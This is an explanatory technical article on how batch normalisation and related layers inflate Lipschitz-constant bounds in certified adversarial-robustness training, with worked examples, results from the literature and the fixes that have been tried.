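# Why batch norm and similar layers inflate Lipschitz constants in certified training, and the fixes that have been tried

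## Lipschitz certificates and what batch normalisation does

Batch normalisation, or batch norm, is a layer that rescales the signals inside a neural network so that each has a standard mean and spread. Certified training trains a classifier so that one can prove, for a given input, that no small change to that input alters the answer. A common form of the proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move when the input moves. Batch norm tends to make the computable estimate of that constant so high that one can prove almost nothing.

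### Adversarial perturbations

Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery that hard-to-see changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a trained network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example.

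Many of the defences that followed failed. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) recounts that, soon after one 2018 conference announced its acceptances, other researchers showed that many of the accepted defences did not adequately protect networks. Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will resist the next one, so researchers want a proof. An exact proof is usually impractical because complete verification of ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. A Lipschitz constant gives a cruder proof that requires running the network only once.

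### Lipschitz constants and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for the l2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. L is therefore the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function allows anywhere.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. This is the largest singular value of W, or the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. Convolutions are also linear, so the same rule applies to them. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never enlarges the difference between two inputs and has a constant of 1.

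If one layer can enlarge a change in its input at most threefold, and the next at most fivefold, the two together can enlarge it at most fifteenfold. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the network's constant, called the product bound. Szegedy and colleagues computed the constants for AlexNet's convolutional and fully connected layers and got eight numbers between 2.75 and 11, whose product is roughly 790,000. A small bound rules out adversarial examples, but, as they noted, a bound this large does not show that any exist.

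The product bound can be far too high because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. For example, one layer might multiply one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they return the input unchanged and have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The bound's advantage is that it is fast to compute. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) used it in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* to certify the entire test set of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, needed more than ten hours for the same images, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

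### From margin to radius

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Write F_y for the winning score and F_j for a rival's. The margin M is F_y minus the largest of the rival scores. Now move the input by a perturbation δ. The vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖ in total, and the worst case for the winner is that all of this movement goes into two scores, with F_y falling by a and F_j rising by b. The two are subject to a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at L‖δ‖/√2 each, and it then comes to √2 · L‖δ‖. While this stays below M, no rival can overtake. The answer is safe against every perturbation shorter than

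r = M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, covers it for other norms. Any upper bound on the constant can replace L without making the certificate false, though a loose bound gives a smaller radius. An underestimate can make the certificate false, which is a practical concern because power iteration, the usual way to compute spectral norms, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early gives radii that are too large.

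When the last layer is linear, with one row of weights w_i per class, a slightly tighter version of the certificate bounds the gap between two scores directly. It replaces √2 · L with ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last one.

With a margin of 1, the radius is 0.707 if L is 1 and 0.007 if L is 100. The usual test radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Certifying an image at that radius requires a margin of about 0.2 if L is 1, about 20 if L is 100, and nearly 160,000 with AlexNet's 790,000.

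A perturbation of l2 length 36/255 could shift one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. The figure comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose the radius to give an l2 ball about the same volume as the set of images in which no value moves by more than 2/255. The paper multiplies 2/255 by √(d/π), where d is the dimension of the input. This gives 36/255 when d is 1,024, the number of pixels, but would give close to 63/255 if the three colours were counted separately. The radius is best taken as a convention that makes results comparable.

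A large margin alone does not protect a network against small perturbations. Brau and colleagues mapped the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a standard 56-layer residual network and for a 1-Lipschitz network, in which no layer can enlarge a perturbation. The standard network's margin was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula above, a drop that steep requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, for which a margin of 0.34 is enough.

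### Training for the certificate

Scaling the outputs down does not help, because halving every score halves both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Only their ratio matters, and ordinary training does not reward improving it. Certified training adds that incentive in one of two ways.

One approach is to penalise the bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate L at each training step and add √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is the radius they want to certify. The loss is then low only if the correct class still scores highest, which the optimiser can achieve by widening the margin or lowering L. Leino and colleagues add an extra class whose score is the highest that any rival could reach, relative to the winning class, within the target radius. If the extra class scores highest, the prediction counts as uncertified. Because the extra class is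 never the correct label, standard training lowers its score relative to the correct class.

The alternative is to build every layer to be 1-Lipschitz, most often with orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices, so that the product bound stays at 1 throughout training. The loss still has to encourage a large margin, because otherwise the certificates are correct but close to zero.

Success is measured by certified accuracy, also called verified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof covers the stated radius. Correctness is required because a certificate around a wrong answer guarantees only that the answer stays wrong. Attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps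 while staying within the radius. An input that withstands one attack may still fail under another. The true share of inputs that are both correct and stable is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the attack accuracy.

Leino and colleagues reported both for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
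| Standard | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| With the extra class | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |

For the standard network, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 31.9%, and the product bound was on the order of ten million. The network trained for the certificate had a bound of 15.8. An optimiser searching for the steepest change found a ratio of 11.0, so the bound was at most about 44% too high. Training for the certificate made the network less sensitive and the bound tighter, but lowered its clean accuracy by 8.7 points.

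Results have improved a good deal since. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached 73.2% certified accuracy at the same radius, with 85.0% clean accuracy. A larger model trained with additional synthetic images reached 81.7% certified and 92.7% clean accuracy.

### Batch norm in training and at inference

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalisation in *Batch Normalization* to make deep networks train faster. As a network's early layers change during training, the distribution of inputs to its later layers shifts, and those layers must keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that holding the mean and variance of these inputs steady removes much of this problem and permits higher learning rates. With batch norm, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. A certified network without batch norm needs another source of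 that stability.

The layer usually sits between a convolution and the activation after it, and it treats each channel, meaning each feature map that the convolution produces, separately. For a value x in channel i it computes

y = γᵢ · (x − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε) + βᵢ.

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division numerically stable. The scale γᵢ and shift βᵢ are learned, so the network can undo the normalisation. If γᵢ equals the standard deviation and βᵢ equals the mean, the layer returns its input, apart from the effect of ε.

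During training, μᵢ and σᵢ² come from the current mini-batch, the handful of images that the network processes together, pooled over all positions in the feature map. The output for one image then depends on which other images happen to be in the batch. That will not do for a deployed classifier, whose answer should depend on its input alone, so at inference fixed statistics take over. In practice these are moving averages that the layer stores while it trains, and the stored variance is the running variance. With every quantity in the formula now constant, the layer is affine:

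y = [γᵢ / √(σᵢ² + ε)] · x + constant.

The added constant cancels when one compares two inputs, so batch norm multiplies the size of any change in channel i by the channel factor, |γᵢ| / √(σᵢ² + ε). Written as a matrix, the layer is diagonal, so its spectral norm is the largest channel factor, as Tsuzuku and colleagues note. Nothing in the formula keeps this norm near 1, and the product bound multiplies it by the spectral norms of the convolutions.

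The two modes complicate certified training because the certificate applies to the network at inference, when the statistics are fixed, but any penalty on L is applied during training, when the variances change from batch to batch.

Layer norm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed as an alternative, has no such split. It takes its statistics from a single input, across the H units of a layer. If the units have values a₁ to a_H, then

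μ = (1/H) Σ aᵢ,  σ = √[(1/H) Σ (aᵢ − μ)²],

and each unit's output is gᵢ · (aᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ, with a learned gain gᵢ and bias bᵢ. All the units share one mean and one spread, while each input brings its own. The computation is the same in training and at inference, and it works with a batch of one.

Layer norm is no better for certification. Its divisor σ changes with the input, so the layer is not affine even at inference and has no fixed scaling factor to use in a bound. When the units of a layer all take nearly the same value, σ is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly enlarges small differences between them; Brau and colleagues describe the gain as diverging. In the form given here, layer norm has no finite Lipschitz constant. Adding a small constant to the denominator makes the Lipschitz constant finite but large. Szegedy and colleagues had already worked this out for contrast normalisation,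 an older layer that divides a signal by a power of the sum of its squared length and a constant. Their bound grows without limit as the constant shrinks.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists batch norm, pooling and attention among the components that Lipschitz-based certification seldom uses, because they either loosen the Lipschitz bound or have no finite bound. Batch norm always has a finite Lipschitz constant at inference, so the difficulty is the size of that constant.

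## How channels with small weights give batch norm a large constant

Batch norm's channel factor, dᵢ = |γᵢ| / √(σᵢ² + ε), is large when the stored variance σᵢ² is small. A channel can have a small variance because its weights are small or because the data vary little in the direction of its weights. Both causes raise the product bound, but only the second makes the network itself more sensitive.

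### The largest channel factor

Batch norm's Lipschitz constant at inference is its largest channel factor, so a single channel can make it large. A layer with 511 channels of factor 1 and one channel of factor 100 has a constant of 100. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) instead uses the square root of the sum of the squared factors, which is a valid upper bound but can be far too high. For 512 channels of factor 1, it gives 22.6, while the layer's actual constant is 1.

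### How the weights enter

Batch norm usually follows a linear layer or a convolution. Write x for the input to that layer and wᵢ for the weights that produce channel i. In a convolution, x is the patch of the feature map under the filter, and wᵢ is the filter written out as a vector. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of x, which records how much the entries of x vary and how far they vary together. The channel's value is wᵢᵀx plus a bias, and its variance is

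σᵢ² = wᵢᵀ Σ wᵢ.

The running variance follows this value with a short delay.

It helps to split wᵢ into its length ‖wᵢ‖ and its direction uᵢ, a vector of length 1. Let sᵢ = √(uᵢᵀ Σ uᵢ), which is the standard deviation of the data along that direction. Then σᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · sᵢ, and with ε left out the channel factor becomes

dᵢ = |γᵢ| / (‖wᵢ‖ · sᵢ).

Halving the length of the filter doubles the factor, and so does halving the spread of the data along it.

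The two causes have different effects once one treats the linear layer and the batch norm after it as a single linear map, the joint map. Engineers routinely merge the two layers in this way to save computation on phones and other devices. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) gives the formula: row i of the merged weight matrix is γᵢwᵢ / √(σᵢ² + ε). With σᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · sᵢ and ε left out, this row is

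γᵢuᵢ / sᵢ.

Small weights shrink the signal and increase the batch norm factor by the same proportion, so the filter's length cancels while the spread sᵢ remains.

### Two examples

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, with γ = 1 in both channels and ε ignored.

In example (a), the two inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix. The weight matrix W = diag(1, 0.01) leaves the first input unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01. The channels then have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, so batch norm multiplies them by 1 and 100. This undoes the scaling by W, so the joint map is the identity.

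In example (b) the weight matrix is the identity, but the second input has a variance of only 0.0001. The channels again have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, so batch norm again multiplies them by 1 and 100. Because the identity matrix doesn't shrink the second input first, the joint map multiplies a change in that input by 100.

| | (a) Small weights | (b) Flat data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix W | diag(1, 0.01) | diag(1, 1) |
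| Input covariance Σ | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 0.0001) |
| Channel factors | 1 and 100 | 1 and 100 |
| Spectral norm of W | 1 | 1 |
| Product bound | 100 | 100 |
| Constant of the joint map | 1 | 100 |

The product bound is the same for both layers. It is exact in example (b) but a hundred times too high in example (a), where a certificate based on it would have a hundredth of the radius that the true constant allows. Small weights alone thus inflate the product bound, but the true constant becomes large when the data hardly vary in some direction.

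The sensitivity in example (b) matters even though ordinary inputs vary little in the second coordinate. They typically differ from the mean there by about 0.01, which batch norm scales to about 1. But an attacker isn't limited to the variation found in the data. A perturbation of 0.1 in that coordinate, ten times its usual spread, moves the output by 10, while the same perturbation in the first coordinate moves it by 0.1.

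A low-variance direction can combine several inputs. Take two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.99. Let one filter add them and another subtract one from the other, with both filters scaled to length 1. The sum has a variance of 1.99 and the difference a variance of 0.01, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the two channels by about 0.71 and 10. The weight matrix is orthogonal, so its own Lipschitz constant is 1, but the filters and batch norm together have a constant of 10. Filters that take differences between neighbouring pixels are useful for finding edges, and they pick out the directions in which smooth images vary least.

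Most layers will mix the two causes, and a short calculation limits how much of the bound can come from small weights. Let k be the channel with the largest factor. The product bound is dₖ‖W‖. The joint map's constant is at least the length of its k-th row, which is dₖ‖wₖ‖. The bound is therefore too high by a factor of at most

‖W‖ / ‖wₖ‖.

This ratio is 100 in example (a) and 1 in example (b). Small weights inflate the Lipschitz constant only when a filter's norm is small compared with the spectral norm of its whole layer.

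Computing the joint map's constant removes this error, but only where batch norm directly follows a linear layer. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) describes a common residual block in which batch norm and a ReLU come before each of two convolutions. The first batch norm in this block receives the sum of several earlier outputs, so there is no single preceding convolution to merge it with. One can instead merge its factor d with the following convolution, because a positive factor passes through a ReLU: ReLU(dz + β) = d · ReLU(z + β/d). Small outgoing weights can then offset a large factor, as small incoming weights do in example (a).

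### Why shrinking the weights achieves little

If a training method halves every weight in W to lower the Lipschitz constant, every standard deviation halves, every channel factor doubles, and the joint map does not change. The product bound does not change either, if it includes batch norm. A bound that left out batch norm would fall by half, even though the network still computed the same function.

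This property, called scale invariance, also weakens ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Gouk and colleagues cite a 2017 result that weight decay has no regularising benefit when combined with batch norm. It does change the effective learning rate, but one could do that by changing the learning rate itself.

A comparison by Tsuzuku and colleagues fits this account. They trained a 16-layer residual network with batch norm on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked it with perturbations of l2 length 0.5. Accuracy under attack was 21.0% with weight decay, 20.4% with a penalty on the spectral norms of the weights, and 17.9% for a Parseval network, which pushes its weight matrices towards orthogonality. Clean accuracy was about 98.3% for all three. Neither of the methods aimed at the Lipschitz constant did better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and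 colleagues explain that the batch norm layers cancel the regularisation of the weights. The figures support this explanation but do not prove it, because an attack does not measure the Lipschitz constant.

Scale invariance also holds for each filter separately, which is why the product bound becomes so loose. If one short filter shrinks a hundredfold and the others stay the same, its channel factor rises a hundredfold, but the spectral norm of W hardly changes because the longer filters determine it. If that channel already had the largest factor, the product bound rises nearly a hundredfold, while the network's outputs stay the same. Apart from the effect of ε, the ordinary training loss does not keep the filters at similar lengths.

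The reverse operation rescales every filter to length 1 and adjusts its stored mean and variance to match. This tightens the bound without changing the outputs. In example (a), it turns W into the identity and lowers the product bound from 100 to 1. For a fully connected layer with n outputs, a matrix with rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of at most √n, so the rescaled bound is at most √n times the joint map's constant, or 8 times with 64 outputs.

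Dividing the whole batch norm layer by its constant is a different and damaging operation. In example (a), it would change the channel factors from 1 and 100 to 0.01 and 1. Since W has already multiplied the second channel by 0.01, the joint map would shrink both inputs a hundredfold because one channel has small weights. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tried scaling batch norm to a constant of 1 and found that the networks tended to diverge or fail to train.

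Weight normalisation, a related method, learns each filter's length and direction separately by dividing the filter wᵢ by its length and multiplying it by a learned gain gᵢ. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that its constant has the same form as batch norm's, with ‖wᵢ‖ in place of the standard deviation. The factor |gᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖ is large for a short filter, but row i of the joint map always has length |gᵢ|. Weight normalisation thus behaves like batch norm on data with Σ equal to the identity. It can produce the loose bound of example (a) but not the real sensitivity of example (b), because its scaling does not depend on the data.

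A learned scale without any division avoids both effects. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, built a certified residual network that has no normalisation but keeps a learned multiplier for each channel. Its blocks compute

y = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x),

where L is the number of blocks and β holds the multipliers. A multiplier can grow if training makes it grow, but it does not rise automatically when a filter shrinks. The whole block is also linear, so one can compute its constant as that of a single convolution.

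### What epsilon limits

Because of ε, a channel factor cannot exceed |γᵢ| / √ε, which is about 316 for γ = 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵. The factor comes close to this limit when the channel's standard deviation falls well below √ε, which is about 0.003 here.

The following values continue example (a), with an input of variance 1, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, as the second weight shrinks:

| Weight | Channel factor | Weight × factor |
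|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 95.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 301.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 316.1 | 0.03 |

The last column is the channel's entry in the joint map. Down to a weight of about 0.01, the factor almost completely offsets the shrinking weight. Below that, ε dominates the divisor, so scale invariance breaks down and the channel's entry approaches zero. A channel with almost no weight therefore adds almost nothing to the network's output, even though its factor is as large as ε allows.

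If the data do not vary at all along a filter, the filter's row in the joint map has length |γᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖ / √ε. This is again 316 for a filter of length 1, and 3,162 for a filter of length 10, but now the joint map really is that sensitive. Limiting the weights does help in this case, because the variance is zero whatever their length, so shrinking them does not raise the channel factor.

Placing ε differently would remove this exception. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) uses the divisor √(wᵢᵀ(Σ + εI)wᵢ), which adds ε‖wᵢ‖² to the variance instead of ε. The joint map is then scale-invariant for weights of any size, and each of its rows has length at most |γᵢ| / √ε.

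Epsilon keeps the product bound finite but still too large to be useful, because the bound multiplies the layers' constants together. With γ = 1, each batch norm layer has a limit of 316, so two layers at the limit contribute a factor of 100,000, and 20 layers contribute 10⁵⁰. Raising ε to 0.001 would lower the limit to about 32 per layer, but 20 layers at that limit would still contribute about 10³⁰.

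### Batch norm in training mode

In training mode, changing one image alters the batch statistics and hence the outputs for the other images, so the layer is a map from batches to batches. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (Roulet and Harchaoui, 2020) proves that this map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/√ε when γ = 1.

Their proof takes the subtraction and the division in turn. Subtracting the batch mean is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. For the division, let x hold the m centred values of one channel, and let f = √(‖x‖²/m + ε) be the divisor. The derivative of x/f is the matrix

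I/f − xxᵀ/(m f³).

Roulet and Harchaoui add the norms of the two terms, which gives at most about 1.09/√ε, and round this up to 2/√ε. A slightly smaller bound holds because the second term only reduces the stretching. It lowers the stretch along x from 1/f to ε/f³ and leaves it at 1/f in every perpendicular direction. Since f is never smaller than √ε, the constant is at most 1/√ε. The layer reaches this bound when all values of a channel in the batch are equal. For ε = 10⁻⁵, 2/√ε is 632 and 1/√ε is 316.

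These bounds hold for every possible batch, including batches of identical images, so they don't depend on the weights or the data. Near a particular batch, the layer multiplies the size of a change in its input by at most 1/f, the channel factor computed with the batch's own variance instead of the running variance. A filter with small weights therefore has a large factor in training as well.

In training mode, adding the same amount to every value of a channel across the batch doesn't change the output, and enlarging all the deviations from the mean by the same proportion barely changes it, as long as the variance is well above ε. At inference, the layer multiplies both kinds of change by the fixed factor, so a certificate has to cover them.

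Roulet and Harchaoui also calculated how batch norm affects a bound for VGG, a 16-layer image classifier, using batches of 128 images. Their bound limits how fast the output can change with the weights rather than with the input, but it includes the same constant for batch norm. Adding batch norm raised the bound at ε = 0.01 and lowered it at ε = 100. The layer lowers the bound by limiting the size of the signals, but a small ε raises it by making the layer very steep near zero. At ε = 100 the layer can't enlarge any signal, since 1/√ε is 0.1, but this ε is ten million times the usual value.

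### Channel factors in trained networks

Some of the clearest measurements come from work on quantisation, which speeds up a network by storing its weights as small integers, often of 8 bits. If all the weights in a layer share one numerical range, a few very large weights make the steps between representable values coarse. Like the Lipschitz constant of batch norm, the range depends on the most extreme channel rather than the typical one.

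*A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets* (2018) examined MobileNetV1, an image classifier designed for phones. Its depthwise convolutions filter each channel separately. In the first such layer, 6 of the 32 channels had batch norm factors far larger than the rest. These channels output only zeros, so their variance was zero and only ε limited their factors. The channels that carried information had small factors, so the batch norm layer's constant comes entirely from channels that contribute nothing to classifying ordinary images.

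*Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) reports that basic 8-bit quantisation with one range per layer completely destroyed MobileNetV1's accuracy. A major cause was merging batch norm into channels whose output was always zero, and a remedy aimed at those channels reduced the accuracy loss to 10%.

It is less clear whether these channels resemble example (a) or (b). If short filters were the only cause of large factors, merging the layers would cancel the effect and leave no unusual weights. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) found that MobileNetV1's weights had much larger outliers after merging than before. This suggests that the data vary little along some filters, though differences in γ could also contribute.

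In a depthwise layer, an output may always be zero because its input is always zero, for instance when an earlier ReLU never switches on for real images. The joint map then has a large entry, but a perturbation is amplified by that entry only if it is large enough to switch the ReLU on. The product bound counts the entry in full because it assumes that every ReLU lets every change through. The bound can therefore exceed the network's sensitivity near real images, even with batch norm merged into the convolution.

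Inactive channels also occur in networks other than MobileNet. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019), in *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that whole filters become inactive even when no part of training is designed to deactivate them. This happens in convolutional networks with batch norm and ReLU that are trained with weight decay and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. An inactive filter gives batch norm a large constant only if its γ does not shrink along with its standard deviation. In the six MobileNetV1 channels, γ evidently did not shrink enough.

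Than's measurements seem to show the opposite effect. Than trained a ResNet18, a residual network with 20 batch norm layers, on CIFAR-10 and recorded the variance of each batch norm layer's input. The variances were small at first, but in several layers they soon grew well above 1. After training, the product of 1/σ over all 20 layers was about 10⁻²⁵, a geometric mean of roughly 0.06 per layer. Than concludes that batch norm can reduce a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of layers.

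These figures give one variance per layer, but the constant depends on the channel with the smallest variance. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, a single dead channel would raise a layer's constant from 0.06 to 316. Scale invariance also explains part of the reduction, because larger weights produce larger variances and so smaller factors. The weights in Than's ResNet18 grew during training, and the product of their norms reached about 10⁵⁰. Multiplying this by 10⁻²⁵ still leaves a bound of about 10²⁵, far too high to certify anything. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that the true constant of a network with batch norm can also grow exponentially with depth, so multiplying the layers' constants may not be the only reason the bound is this large.

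## Whether deep normalised networks are really more sensitive

A product bound of 10²⁵ does not show how sensitive the network itself is. The theorem that a normalised network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth is compatible with Than's conclusion that normalisation shrinks it exponentially, because the two results rest on different assumptions about the size of the weights. Attacks on trained networks suggest that batch norm has a more modest effect, usually making a network trained in the ordinary way easier to fool.

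### Growth with weights that preserve distances

In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues analyse a network with orthogonal weight matrices and no activation functions. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances, so the linear layers cannot enlarge a perturbation. The input is a matrix X with one row per example in the batch and one column per channel. Each layer multiplies X by its weight matrix, then divides each column by that column's length. This is batch norm without the centring, ε, γ and β. They prove that, for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least C · e^(cm), where C and c are positive constants independent of m.

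Their proof follows two nearly equal inputs through the layers.

1. They measure how evenly a matrix X spreads over its directions by its isotropy, the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of XᵀX divided by their ordinary mean. Isotropy is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and equally long. It is 0 when X is rank-deficient, meaning that one column is a combination of the others.
2. While the isotropy is below a chosen level, such as 0.9, some orthogonal matrix followed by normalisation multiplies it by at least a fixed number r greater than 1. A random orthogonal matrix achieves this on average, so at least one matrix must achieve it.
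3. The first input, X₀, has columns of length 1 that are nearly parallel, with an inner product of 1 − τ between any two. Its smallest singular value is √τ. They choose τ just large enough for m layers to bring the isotropy up to the chosen level, so τ shrinks exponentially as m grows.
4. The second input, Y₀, is X₀ with one of its smallest singular values replaced by zero. The two inputs are only √τ apart, but Y₀ is rank-deficient. Multiplying by a matrix and rescaling columns cannot raise the rank, so Y₀ stays rank-deficient through every layer.
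5. After m layers, the smallest singular value of the first matrix is at least √δ, where δ does not depend on m. Every rank-deficient matrix lies at least that far from it. The outputs are therefore at least √δ apart, and the ratio of output change to input change is at least √(δ/τ), which grows exponentially with m.

Two channels are enough for this, and wider networks can contain the two-channel one. The proof also extends to batch norm with centring and to ReLU networks, where a shift of β = 2 keeps every signal positive, so the ReLUs have no effect. A linear classifier placed halfway between the two outputs gives an input a margin that does not shrink with depth, but an exponentially small perturbation still changes the input's label.

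The theorem omits ε, and without ε even a single normalisation layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. A column of length t and its negative are 2t apart, but normalisation moves them to a distance of 2, however small t is. The theorem's construction is more informative than its statement, because the same growth can occur without tiny signals.

### A two-channel example

In one example, two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation ρ is very close to 1, as might be true of neighbouring pixels. Each layer rotates the pair by 30 degrees and then applies batch norm with γ = 1. The rotation gives the channels variances of 1 + 0.866ρ and 1 − 0.866ρ and a covariance of ρ/2. With ρ near 1, their standard deviations are about 1.37 and 0.37, so batch norm multiplies the channels by about 0.73 and 2.73. The usual ε of 10⁻⁵ is too small to matter here.

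After normalisation, the correlation between the channels is

ρ′ = (ρ/2) / √(1 − 0.75ρ²).

If ρ = cos θ and ρ′ = cos θ′, this simplifies to tan θ′ = 2 tan θ. The angle θ between the two channels roughly doubles at each layer while it is small. Starting from tan θ = 0.001, the channels develop as follows:

| Layers | Correlation | Smallest standard deviation in any direction | Growth since the input |
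|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999995 | 0.0007 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9995 | 0.023 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 776 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1,392 |

The two inputs are almost equal in every ordinary image, and the layers gradually amplify their small difference until its signal is as strong as their sum. To do so, the first ten layers must amplify some change in the input by a factor of at least 776, even though every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1.

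### The same network with fixed statistics

Soleymani and colleagues prove their theorem for a different function from the one that is certified. They normalise each input matrix by its own column lengths, as batch norm does in training, and compare two whole batches. A certificate compares two versions of one image passed through the same network at inference, when the normalisation statistics are fixed.

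The growth still occurs after this change if the stored statistics come from data like X₀. With the statistics fixed, the network is a single linear map that turns X₀ into the same well-spread output as before. This map raises the smallest singular value of the data from √τ to at least √δ, so its spectral norm must be at least √(δ/τ). The inference network has the same exponential lower bound as the network in the theorem.

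But the data also limit the Lipschitz constant of a linear network, regardless of its depth. After the last batch norm with γ = 1, each of the k output channels has a variance of at most 1 on the data. Each channel is a weighted sum of the inputs, so if the data have a standard deviation of at least s in every direction, its weight vector has length at most 1/s. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most √k / s.

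In the example, this limit is √2 / 0.0007, or about 2,000. The true constant of the first ten layers is therefore between 776 and 2,000, while their product bound is about 15,600. The bound is 8 to 20 times too high, but most of its growth reflects real sensitivity. This sensitivity comes from dividing by a small spread, as in the earlier case of flat data, but here the division happens in small steps over many layers.

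The constant keeps growing with depth only if the data become flatter as the network gets deeper, and in the theorem, shrinking τ makes them flatter. Soleymani and colleagues note that Meterez and colleagues showed in 2024 how a linear network with batch norm can avoid exploding gradients when its input batch satisfies a full-rank condition. Their own result shows that such a condition is necessary.

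The limit disappears when the data do not vary at all in some direction. If the two inputs in the example are always exactly equal, each layer with its statistics fixed is the same linear map, with eigenvalues 1 and 2. This map preserves any change that moves both inputs together and doubles a change in another direction. The Lipschitz constant is about 2,000 after ten layers and about two million after 20. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because none of its images has a component in the direction that doubles.

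The limit of √k / s depends on the network being linear. A ReLU network applies different linear maps in different regions of its input space, and a steep slope in a small region may add little to the variance of the output.

### Random pairs and noisy images

Soleymani and colleagues tested a two-channel network numerically, choosing each rotation from a grid of angles to increase isotropy the most. The distance between the constructed inputs, divided by its starting value, grew exponentially with depth, as it did for randomly rotated copies of the pair. For ordinary pairs, which differed by random Gaussian noise, the median and 95th percentile of this ratio barely changed with depth.

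A typical small change is therefore harmless in this network. This doesn't improve a Lipschitz certificate, because the certificate has to hold for the worst pair of inputs.

They then looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. A photograph, treated as a matrix of pixel values, is usually close to low rank, with most of its energy in a few singular components. If normalisation amplifies new directions, noise that adds such directions should do more harm than noise of the same energy within the image's existing directions. They tested this on a ResNet56 with batch norm, trained on CIFAR-10, using four kinds of noise. One changed each pixel independently, a second and a third added the same random offsets across whole rows or whole columns, and the last altered only the image's singular values. The noise in the singular values reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much less than the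 other three. In one example, it made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8, but the network still classified the digit correctly, while barely noticeable pixel noise led to a confident wrong answer.

The theorem is only loosely related to this test. The rows of the theorem's matrix are different examples in a batch, whereas in the test they are rows of pixels in one image. A convolutional network at inference normalises neither matrix by its own column lengths. Rank also poorly explains the effect of the noise in rows and columns, which did considerable harm even though it often left the image's effective rank unchanged or lowered it. The harm seems to depend more on whether the noise leaves the image's own subspace than on whether it raises the rank.

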